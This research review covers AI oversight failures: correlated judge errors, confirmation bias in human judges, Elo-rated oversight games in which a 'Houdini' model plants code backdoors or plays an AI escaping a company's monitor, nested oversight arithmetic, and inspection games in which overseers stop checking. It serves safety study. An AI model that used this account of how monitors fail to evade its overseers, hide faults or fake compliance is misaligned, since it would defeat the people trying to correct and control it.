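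A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So a developer who avoids self-preference by using a different model as judge can still get inflated marks if the two models are similar.

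The trend calls for caution because the models are old by current standards and the tests are multiple-choice. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of it. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, capable models will all "fail" that question in the same way. As a model makes fewer real errors, such questions make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Goel and colleagues did check whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect.

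Pairs of overseers can also improve while the correlation between their misses rises. Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of violations, with a correlation of 0.3. Then 8.8% of violations get past both. If two better overseers each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, 3.1% get past both. But the second overseer in the better pair catches only 38% of the violations that the first misses, compared with 56% in the weaker pair. The danger is that a developer sees the overseers agree more often and takes this as growing evidence that they are right.

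### When the evidence itself shares a mistake

All these measurements depend on knowing the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues focus on research where nobody knows it, in particular AI-run research into whether the next AI system is safe. They argue that a safety assessment, which would combine many such results, could be badly wrong even if each result were sound within its stated uncertainty.

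This is because the results may depend on the same things. The agents that produce them share weights, training data and reward models, the reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrongly reassuring. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, then the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would not lower that minimum.

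Human review doesn't fully solve this, even though people don't share weights with the agents. Training agents for human approval leaves them with the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, which reviewers have no practice in spotting. One example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under test what the test is for. The volume of AI research adds to the problem, because someone has to trace the connections between more results. If an agent picks out a few key papers, the evidence is easier to combine, but people then have to trust the agent's selection.

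One reply is that human research has the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists shared a belief in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and the field later corrected the mistake. AI research therefore only has to be no worse than human research, and in some ways its shared errors are easier to study. A developer can repeat a project with models from several families, change the assumption the results share, or test agents on solved research problems whose answers they haven't seen. Bowkis and colleagues partly agree. They accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, and they note that forecasters and safety engineers already have methods for combining evidence that isn't independent.

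Their answer is that safety research lacks safe feedback, whereas physics could rely on further experiments. This answer holds for the final decision about whether to deploy a system, but it is much weaker for the many smaller tasks where later work can safely reveal a mistake. The paper does not estimate how much more often AI research shares errors than human research does. The nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks. On Kohli's three datasets, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while the equivalent figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8.

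### Human judges who already know the AI's answer

Many oversight methods end with a person's verdict, and a person who has seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent check on it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, people who could question a language model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Questioning may have helped these non-experts find the model's errors, but a reanalysis of the data also fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one, averaging 4.5 turns against 5.6, and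 3.6 against 5.8 in a replication. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning does harm. The simpler strategy would stop helping once the model knew everything the person knows. The reading-comprehension questions showed no such pattern in conversation length.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), subjects that most participants would know little about. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

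In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's initial answer every time. They moved towards that answer whether or not it was right. On average, someone who started undecided, at 50%, ended up 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% confident when it was wrong.

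Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, which needs replication, these participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and their final probabilities were less well calibrated.

The second experiment gave people a better chance by allowing about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. All of them saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, and half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written for them to research when checking the answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely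 to be useful.

Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the later group, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims unrelated to its mistake.

Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 74% for people who had seen its answer. If the unaided researchers and the AI made different mistakes, combining their separate answers could have helped, and showing people the AI's answer first may have lost that benefit. This reading is tentative because the comparison group had only ten people, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106.

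AI judges may be open to similar influence. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 simulation, reports that the audited model's explanations changed about one in eight auditor verdicts to "compliant". Because the simulation was informal, it is better evidence that explanations can sway an auditor than of how often they do. It still supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

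### What this means for methods that end with a human verdict

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of human judges, as it is of AI overseers, because a participant who accepted every AI answer in these experiments would have scored 75%. In the first experiment, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, so they missed about 62% of its errors. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was consistently wrong, or that could deceive without contradicting itself.

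A test of an oversight method should therefore report how judges do when the AI is wrong, and compare them with judges who see only the AI's preferred answer and its argument. Many experiments use an easier comparison, in which the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a method beat the harder comparison. Their own experiments used simple methods, two-option questions and models that are now old, so they don't show that more elaborate methods, such as a full debate between two AI systems, would fail.

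Judges should record their own view before they see the AI's, then see the case for both sides. This is harder when the judge can guess what the AI will say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The judge already knows the model's answer, has seen the model be right about many other things, and may work for a company that would like the claim to be true. Hiding the answer would do little here, so the judge needs evidence that doesn't come from the model.

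## Overseers weaker than the systems they check

An overseer with good evidence and no bias can still approve bad work if the system it checks is better at the task. How often this happens depends largely on whether checking the work is easier than doing it.

Checking work is sometimes clearly easier than doing it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, because the rules list everything a solution needs. A weak overseer can go through that list however clever the solver was. Most work has no complete list. Someone who checks a business plan against every criterion they can think of will still approve a plan that fails for a reason they haven't thought of. Noticing the missing criterion may take more understanding than writing a plan that meets the others.

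Checking is harder still when the actor wants to hide something. A prompt that Engels and colleagues wrote for their experiments describes a function that should report whether a number is odd but has an extra line that makes it wrong for 354. A test on a hundred random numbers would probably miss this, but anyone who read the code would see it. If the fault depended on how computers round decimals, the reader would also have to know about rounding. The reviewer has to rule out every possible fault, because a saboteur needs only one that the reviewer won't think of.

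Developers can compensate by giving the overseer more time, better tools or information that the actor lacks. Engels and colleagues tried to quantify how large a gap in ability these advantages can cover.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

On the tasks researchers care about most, they can't directly measure how well a weaker overseer checks a stronger system because nobody would know whether the AI had achieved the goal, as *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* explains. Engels and colleagues therefore used games with a clear winner. The overseer plays the guard, and the other model plays "Houdini", which tries to escape or get something past the guard.

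They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If G is the guard's rating and H is Houdini's:

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the guard wins half the games. It wins 36% if Houdini is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400. These win rates depend only on the gap, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

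Each model has a general rating that represents its overall ability. This rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Each model also has two ratings for each game, one as guard and one as Houdini. The researchers found these game ratings by playing the models against each other and choosing the ratings that best fitted the results. The general ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

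Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating, g, in three stages:

- Up to a threshold g₁, the model can't really play, and its game rating stays at a floor.
- Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, its game rating is floor + α(g − g₁), a straight line with slope α.
- From g₂ upwards, there is no more skill to gain, and the rating stays at a ceiling.

The slope measures how much general ability helps in the game. With a slope of 0.5, a model that is 100 points better in general ability is 50 points better at the game.

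They tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns to say between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who ends a turn on 16 can always reach 21 on the next turn. The first player can always win by saying only 1, then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game. The weakest often failed to make legal moves, those in the middle improved roughly in a straight line, and the strongest found the winning strategy and levelled off. These results support two plateaus, although a ceiling is easiest to reach in a game that a player can solve completely.

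### The four oversight games

In the game Mafia, five villagers play against one secret member of the Mafia. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The villagers act as the overseers. More capable models did better in both roles, but capability helped the villagers more. The experiment tested only this arrangement, with a single liar, so it provides little evidence about collusion, in which several Mafia players could cover for one another.

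In **debate**, two models defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the guard acts as judge, picking the answer it believes. Debate is also a proposed design for real oversight. The main result comes from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge than weak ones. This is the most encouraging pattern of the four, but the stronger judges may already have known more of the answers.

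In **Backdoor Code**, Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program. The program must still pass tests that Houdini can't see, but fail on one input that Houdini names. The guard reads the code five times, and the majority verdict counts. The task was difficult for Houdinis, and guards had higher ratings overall. However, Houdini ratings rose faster with general ability, so Engels and colleagues warn that a future model could be better at hiding faults than at finding them. The guard can only read the code. A real reviewer could also run it, which would help with some faults but not with one that appears only on a rare input.

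In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. For each simulated month, both submit five actions, and the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides what happens. Ability helped both sides and seemed to help the monitors more, though the pattern for the escaping AIs was much noisier. The game contains no real computer system to attack or defend. The narrator's instructions favour detailed plans over vague ones, so the ratings partly measure how well a model writes plans. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the players, so it sometimes judged its own plans.

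Houdini is prompted to deceive in all four games. A model that had learned to deceive through training might be better at it. The guards have an unrealistic advantage because their instructions describe the kind of deception to look for. An overseer in ordinary use sees mostly acceptable work and may not know what a violation would look like.

### Nested oversight

An overseer will usually fail against a much stronger system that is trying to evade it. Many plans for overseeing very capable systems therefore add intermediate steps. In this approach, called nested oversight, each model that passes a check goes on to check a stronger one, up to the target system. Adding steps narrows the gap in capability at each one, but it also creates more places where oversight can fail.

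Engels and colleagues plot the fitted lines for their four games but don't give the slopes and starting points, so this worked example uses illustrative values from the same paper. The target's general rating is 500 points above the first guard's, and both slopes are 1. In the game, the target's Houdini rating is 300 points above the first guard's.

With a slope of 1, the target's 500 extra points of general ability are worth 500 points in the game. A Houdini with the same general ability as the guard would therefore be 200 points behind it. In other words, the game gives the guard a head start of 200 points. If the chain has n equal steps, each Houdini is 500/n points more capable than its guard, and its lead in the game is 500/n − 200. The chain succeeds only if every step does:

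P(chain succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))]^n

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best, but they add only about three percentage points. With ten steps, the guard would win each step 70% of the time, but the whole chain would succeed only 3% of the time.

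The guard's head start matters more than the number of steps. Without one, a single step succeeds 5.3% of the time and two steps 3.7%, so the chain does harm. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case, when both slopes are 1. With a head start of 600 points, one step succeeds 64% of the time and three steps 79%. As the head start becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches

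general gap × ln(10) / 400

which is about one step for every 174 points. In some of the cases they simulated, extra steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. Nested oversight can therefore work very well in principle, but only in games that already favour the overseer.

### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues then used the lines they had fitted to the four games to estimate the chance of overseeing a system 400 general points above the first guard. These estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game:

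| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The guard succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, which is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking answers at random. In the other three games, the guard loses at least 86% of the time.

Oversight is less likely to succeed as the gap between the overseer and the system grows. In a summary of the work, Engels and colleagues report that success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in the latest version of the paper, success in Debate levels off near 50%. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more steps help as the gap widens, because each intermediate model gains more as a guard than as a Houdini. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, Houdinis overtake guards of the same general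 ability, and a single step is best again.

These figures are rough. The tested models' general ratings span only 274 points, so an estimate for a 400-point gap requires extending the fitted lines beyond the data. It also assumes that neither side levels off. If Houdinis leveled off first, oversight would be easier than estimated, and if guards did, it would be harder. Real overseers may also have advantages that these games leave out.

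The formula gives an idea of how large those advantages would have to be. If a developer wants a 95% chance of success across a gap of 400 points, and both slopes are 1, the guard needs a head start of about 912 points with a single step. With two steps, the best choice here, it needs about 834. So over a gap of this size, adding steps helps little, and most of the improvement has to come from making the task easier for the overseer. Engels and colleagues similarly recommend designing oversight so that guards start ahead and gain more from general ability than their opponents do.

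The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The leading models of late 2026 are well beyond that range. Putting their current Arena ratings into the old formula would not work, because a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the same pool, and Arena votes reward answers that people like. Engels and colleagues suspect this second problem is why some models with low general ratings did surprisingly well at the counting game. Applying the method to current models would require running the games again with them and fitting new lines.

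### Whether a model that passes can be trusted

The chain formula assumes that a successful check produces a trustworthy guard for the next step, but winning one of the games doesn't produce one. Villagers who vote out the Mafia player, for example, have identified a liar but haven't made it honest. To continue the chain, the developer still needs an honest model and has to retrain the one that failed or build another.

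Retraining a model after it fails a check, then checking it again, gives a misaligned model more chances to pass. Suppose an overseer misses a misaligned model 10% of the time (an invented figure). The developer retrains the model after each failure, but every new version is still misaligned. If the misses are independent, the chance that one of the first five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The version that passes may be the one best at avoiding detection. A developer should therefore count the failed attempts as evidence about the model that passed, and find out why the earlier versions failed.

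A model can also be honest when someone checks it and still be a poor overseer. It may favour its own work, or approve things because checking takes effort. Inspecting how a model does its own tasks doesn't test how it behaves as an overseer, which is what the next step depends on.

Even a small chance of error at each level adds up. This is simple arithmetic rather than an experimental result. If each level is sound with probability 0.95, the chance that all n levels are sound is 0.95ⁿ:

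| Levels | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |

For a chain of five levels to be sound 95% of the time, each level would need a probability of about 99%.

Developers will probably have to repeat the whole process as they build new systems. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if any failure were permanent. If p is the chance of failure each time and τ is the time between rounds, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after:

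half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a 5% chance of failure per round, the half-life is 13.5 rounds. That is 13.5 years at one round a year, but only about 3.4 years at one every three months. Slowing the release of new systems would therefore reduce the risk per year even if oversight got no better.

### Whether failures at different levels are independent

The levels in a chain of overseers probably aren't independent, because the models may share training data, methods and blind spots. The chance that all five levels are sound is still 77% if each level has a 95% chance of being sound when every level below it is sound. It is harder to know whether that chance stays the same from level to level. If the systems become harder to check and it falls from 95% to 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the chance that all five levels are sound is only 44%.

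Shared causes of failure can also make a chain more likely to work, because every level has to succeed. Suppose all five levels rely on the same test, there is a 5% chance that the test is flawed, and nothing else can go wrong. The whole chain then works 95% of the time, compared with 77% if each level has an independent 5% risk. Shared errors have the opposite effect when two overseers check the same action, because only one of them needs to succeed.

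A flawed test can pass every model in the chain, so five successful checks provide hardly more evidence than one. Later levels may not expose the mistake, because a misaligned guard may have a reason to approve another misaligned model and will be better placed than the guard before it to hide the problem.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and acknowledge that links between steps could make errors larger or smaller. An experiment on a complete chain could let a bad model through at an early level and measure how often later levels discover it. In real use, people could also examine some of the intermediate models directly, with methods that the chain doesn't use.

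## Why an overseer may stop checking: the inspection game

The calculations so far assume that an overseer tries to find violations, but one with no incentive to check may approve work without examining it. The temptation to skip checks grows as the actor improves, because there are fewer violations to find but each check takes as much effort as before.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, have this problem because some of the computers have to verify what others add. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) call it the "verifier's dilemma", a term from a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues. If checking works, no rational party cheats. If nobody cheats and checking takes effort, a verifier does best to report "success" without checking. But if verifiers don't check, parties can gain by cheating again.

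Zhao and colleagues turn this into a theorem with three conditions:

- The verifier's report has only two possible values, such as "success" and "fail".
- Checking honest work always gives the result "success".
- Checking has a cost above zero.

Under these conditions, no system of rewards has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which both sides are honest. In such an equilibrium, neither side chooses at random, and neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the work is always honest, a verifier who checks it will always report "success". A verifier who reports "success" without checking earns the same payments and saves the cost of checking.

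Paying verifiers for catching cheats reduces cheating but cannot eliminate it. If a verifier earns R for each catch and spends c on each check, checking is profitable only while the share of dishonest work is above c/R. With a reward 100 times the cost, cheating can fall to about 1%, but below that verifiers stop checking. One remedy is to plant known violations so that verifiers always have something to find.

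An AI overseer that allows or blocks actions meets the first condition, and it meets the third if its training or its operator penalizes it for the computation it uses. It doesn't quite meet the second, because a real overseer sometimes flags acceptable work. But if false alarms count against it, it has another reason not to check.

### A game between an actor and an overseer

Researchers study this kind of situation with inspection games, in which one party chooses whether to break a rule and another chooses whether to spend effort on checking. Melvin Dresher used one in 1962 to analyse arms-control inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two AI models trained together, a "solver" (the actor) and an "auditor" (the overseer).

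The actor either behaves well or commits a violation, such as giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The overseer decides whether to check, which here means sending the answer to a more expensive review, such as a debate. In the basic version of the model, the review always reaches the right verdict. The payoffs are:

- **Gap:** the difference between the actor's normal reward and what it receives when a check finds a violation. An unchecked violation earns the normal reward.
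- **Gain from misbehaving:** an extra benefit that the actor gets from a violation whether or not anyone checks. Agarwal and colleagues include this because ordinary training can already favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty.
- **Catch reward:** what the overseer earns when a check finds a violation.
- **False-alarm cost:** what the overseer loses when it checks work that turns out to be acceptable.
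- **Audit cost:** what the overseer pays for every check.

Let p be the probability that the actor behaves well and q the probability that the overseer checks. A violation brings the actor its gain for certain and costs it the gap with probability q. The two balance when q × gap = gain, so:

q = gain from misbehaving / gap

The overseer gets nothing if it doesn't check. If it does, it gets on average:

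(1 − p) × catch reward − p × false-alarm cost − audit cost

Setting this to zero gives the point at which checking and not checking are equally good:

p = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

These two probabilities are the game's mixed equilibrium, so called because both sides leave their choice to chance. It exists when the gain is positive but smaller than the gap, and the catch reward is larger than the audit cost. If the overseer checked more often than q, the actor would always behave well, so checking would not be worth the audit cost.

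If the catch reward is 1, the audit cost 0.1, the false-alarm cost 0.5, the gain 0.5 and the gap 2, the actor behaves well 0.9/1.5 = 60% of the time and the overseer checks 0.5/2 = 25% of the time. The other 40% of the work is violations, and the overseer doesn't check three quarters of them, so 30% of all the work is uncaught violations.

### The paradox of penalties

The principal could punish violations more severely. Suppose it doubles the gap from 2 to 4. For comparison, the last column keeps the gap at 2 and halves the overseer's loss from a false alarm.

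| | Original payoffs | Gap doubled | False-alarm cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Work checked | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Caught violations | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Uncaught violations | 30% | 35% | 21% |

The harsher penalty halves the rate of checking but leaves the actor's behaviour unchanged, so more violations go undetected. In equilibrium, how well the actor behaves depends only on the overseer's payoffs, which is why some proposals raise the overseer's reward.

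This result, known as the paradox of penalties, goes back to two papers by the political scientist George Tsebelis in 1989 and 1990. The economist Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that criminals weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment, so harsher punishment should deter them. Tsebelis objected that the chance of punishment isn't fixed, because the police respond to incentives too. He called treating a thinking opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) suggests that the paradox could explain why many field studies failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime.

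A principal who counted only caught violations could easily miss the paradox, because they would see them fall from 10% to 5% and might conclude that the penalty was working. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority in this position, which delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. Harsher expected punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it reduces how much monitoring the authority can get the agent to do.

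The paradox holds only if the overseer is free to check less. If the principal could hold checking at 25% while doubling the gap, the actor would on average lose 1 and gain only 0.5 from a violation, so it would always behave well, as Becker argued. AI developers can partly hold checking fixed by running an overseer on every action, as Claude Code's auto mode does for shell commands, but making sure that the overseer examines each action carefully is harder.

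Critics have also questioned whether the game is realistic. William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook debated with Tsebelis in 1990 whether a single encounter between two players is an adequate model of enforcement, which in practice involves many people who meet repeatedly. Another objection is that the equilibrium requires each player to know the other's payoffs and choose exactly the probability that leaves the other indifferent.

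### What people do in inspection games

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and earned 10 for finding a theft. Everyone played 15 rounds with a punishment of 6 points and 15 with a punishment of 25, in an order that varied between groups.

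The inspectors' payoffs never changed, so the equilibrium rate of theft was 50% throughout. Inspection should have fallen from 83% under the low punishment to 20% under the high one. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The punishment affected theft more than inspection. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulated players who made errors, and concluded that people learn imperfectly from what they see and make imperfect decisions. In their view, harsher punishment deters people because people aren't fully rational.

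Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred rule-breaking. This is weaker evidence against the paradox, because standard theory predicted that fines would work in their version of the game. It also predicted that bonuses for compliance would encourage violations. Both predictions make sense if the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because fines then make it more rewarding to catch a violator, and bonuses make it more expensive to inspect someone who has complied.

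*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in which one participant could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another, the enforcer, paid for a chance of between 25% and 85% of detecting it. When someone had deliberately chosen a higher sanction, enforcers chose a higher chance of detection, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. When a computer drew the sanction at random, its size made no difference to how much detection they chose. The participants who could take the money did not expect more detection when sanctions were higher.

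These enforcers earned nothing for catching violations, so a purely selfish one would always have bought the least detection. They seem to have cared about the charity or felt responsible for enforcing the rule. An AI overseer may have no such motive unless its training produces one, so evidence that people keep checking doesn't show that an AI overseer will.

### What an incentive means for a trained model

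The game's players choose the action with the highest payoff, but a language model doesn't receive money and may not think about rewards at all. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes it more likely to do it. When an overseer loses reward for false alarms and rarely gains any for catches, training makes it check less often, whether or not it reasons about the trade-off.

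This definition avoids part of the objection about rationality, because neither model has to know the other's payoffs. It also limits what the game can explain. If a developer stops training the overseer and deploys it, its incentives in this sense stop changing. The actor's good behavior won't gradually make the overseer check less, although it may already have learned to check too little. The game also can't explain the behavior of the judges in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, because they responded to consequences described in a prompt and were not being trained.

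### Why the equilibrium is unstable

Even if training brought both models to the equilibrium, they would probably not stay there. Suppose that, with the original payoffs, good behaviour rises from 60% to 70%. Each check now lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.15 on average (0.3 − 0.35 − 0.1), so training makes it check less. Once checking drops below 25%, the other model does better by violating, and good behaviour begins to decline. Checking keeps falling until good behaviour is back below 60%, and by then it may be far below 25%. Violations then keep increasing until checking is back above 25%.

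No fixed pair of habits for the actor and overseer is stable. If the actor always behaves well and the overseer always checks, the overseer learns to stop checking. The actor then learns to misbehave, the overseer learns to check again, and the actor goes back to behaving well. Agarwal and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that common learning methods can circle around a mixed equilibrium instead of settling on it.

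The principal could stop the cycle by rewarding the overseer for checking even when the work is acceptable. Good behaviour with constant checking would then be stable, but the principal would have to pay for a review of every answer. The principal would rather have an actor that behaves well and an overseer that rarely needs to check. With fixed rewards, that arrangement can't last if the actor gains anything by misbehaving. But models change gradually during training, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards along the way, before either model has moved far from the behaviour the principal wants.

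### An experiment with two coding models

They tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, as both actor and overseer. The actor received a programming problem and either wrote a solution in Python or abstained. The overseer saw the problem and the program, and either wrote one test to expose a possible bug or abstained. The researchers ran each program against known tests to see whether it was correct.

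Training took 80 rounds. In each, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, and the researchers trained the actor for 75 steps and then the overseer for 75. They then scored the pair on new problems, using a separate scale for what the principal wants:

| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, bug caught | 0.5 |
| Actor abstains | 0.1 |
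| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, bug missed | −1.0 |

The controller used these scores to choose the rewards for later rounds through Thompson sampling, which favours options that have done well but still tries those whose effects are uncertain. The controller gave older scores less weight because the same rewards can have different effects as the models change.

There were three main baselines. One trained the actor alone for the same total number of steps. The other two trained both models with fixed rewards. In the "binary" version, each reward was 0 or 1. The "default" version had a wider range of rewards and penalties, and was also one of the eight sets available to the controller. The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all attempts in which the actor submitted a wrong program instead of a right one or none:

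| Training | Hallucination rate on 200 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Actor alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed binary rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Changing the rewards cut hallucinations by 52% compared with the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest questions, the hallucination rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for fixed binary rewards.

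With the fixed default rewards, the overseer had almost stopped checking partway through training, abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the actor's improvement, which left too little incentive to inspect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the actor was still submitting wrong programs in about 60% of attempts on the held-out problems when training ended. The overseer also received no penalty for abstaining, even when the program was wrong, but a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. An overseer that often failed to write a good test could therefore learn to abstain even when there were many bugs to find.

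The overseer's silence then removed the actor's reason to be careful. Under the default rewards, the actor received 1 for a correct program, −1 for a wrong program that the overseer caught, and 0.1 for abstaining or for a wrong program that the overseer missed. With a silent overseer, guessing was never worse than abstaining. If the overseer had caught half of the wrong programs, the actor would have done better to abstain whenever its chance of being right was below about 38%.

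### How much the experiment supports changing rewards

A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. When trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, the actor learned to abstain on 97.5% of attempts. Its hallucination rate was 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of the problems and abstained on every problem in LiveCodeBench.

The actor trained with changing rewards avoided this collapse, but much of its improvement came from abstaining more. It mostly chose the right problems to skip. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the held-out problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all held-out problems. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99% and 85%. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the actor with fixed binary rewards, and its score on the principal's scale was lower than the untrained model's. The balance it had learned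 between trying and abstaining didn't suit the new problems.

It is also unclear whether the controller's choices produced the improvement. Over the 80 rounds, it picked each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, close to the 10 times each that taking turns would have given. By the end, its estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Perhaps the variety of rewards helped, in which case switching at random might have worked as well, but the main baselines did not include random switching. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

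The trained overseer contributed less to the final result than the trained actor. Before training, the pair scored −0.053 on the principal's scale. Replacing only the overseer with its trained version raised the score to 0.085, replacing only the actor raised it to 0.176, and replacing both raised it to 0.213. The overseer may still have been important during training, because the penalties for caught bugs helped shape the actor.

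The most important limit is that the researchers could test whether each program was correct. Where no such tests exist, Agarwal and colleagues suggest having a more expensive judge, such as a person or a debate, review every answer the overseer flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model can predict which unflagged answers the judge will review, and the principal can penalise both for a violation the judge finds.

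If the judge is accurate, harsher penalties work here even when the overseer never flags anything, because the share of random reviews doesn't fall when behaviour improves. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and the actor gains 0.5 from a violation, a gap of more than 10 deters it. But the method depends on the judge's accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it in their experiment.

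### Clean records and violations that adapt

An overseer can also check too little because it trusts a good record. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model an inspector who must check to learn whether a risk has risen or fallen. An inspector who stops checking when the record looks clean therefore won't notice when the risk returns. If the inspector considers only the immediate benefit of each check, it does no better in the long run by using the record than by ignoring it.

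An inspector who also values information for later decisions keeps checking part of the time. The people under inspection then commit fewer violations, because they know that a clean record won't end the checks. This advantage disappears if they can see the record of detections and work out how suspicious the inspector is. This is a reason to hide an AI overseer's record of detections from the AI system it oversees.

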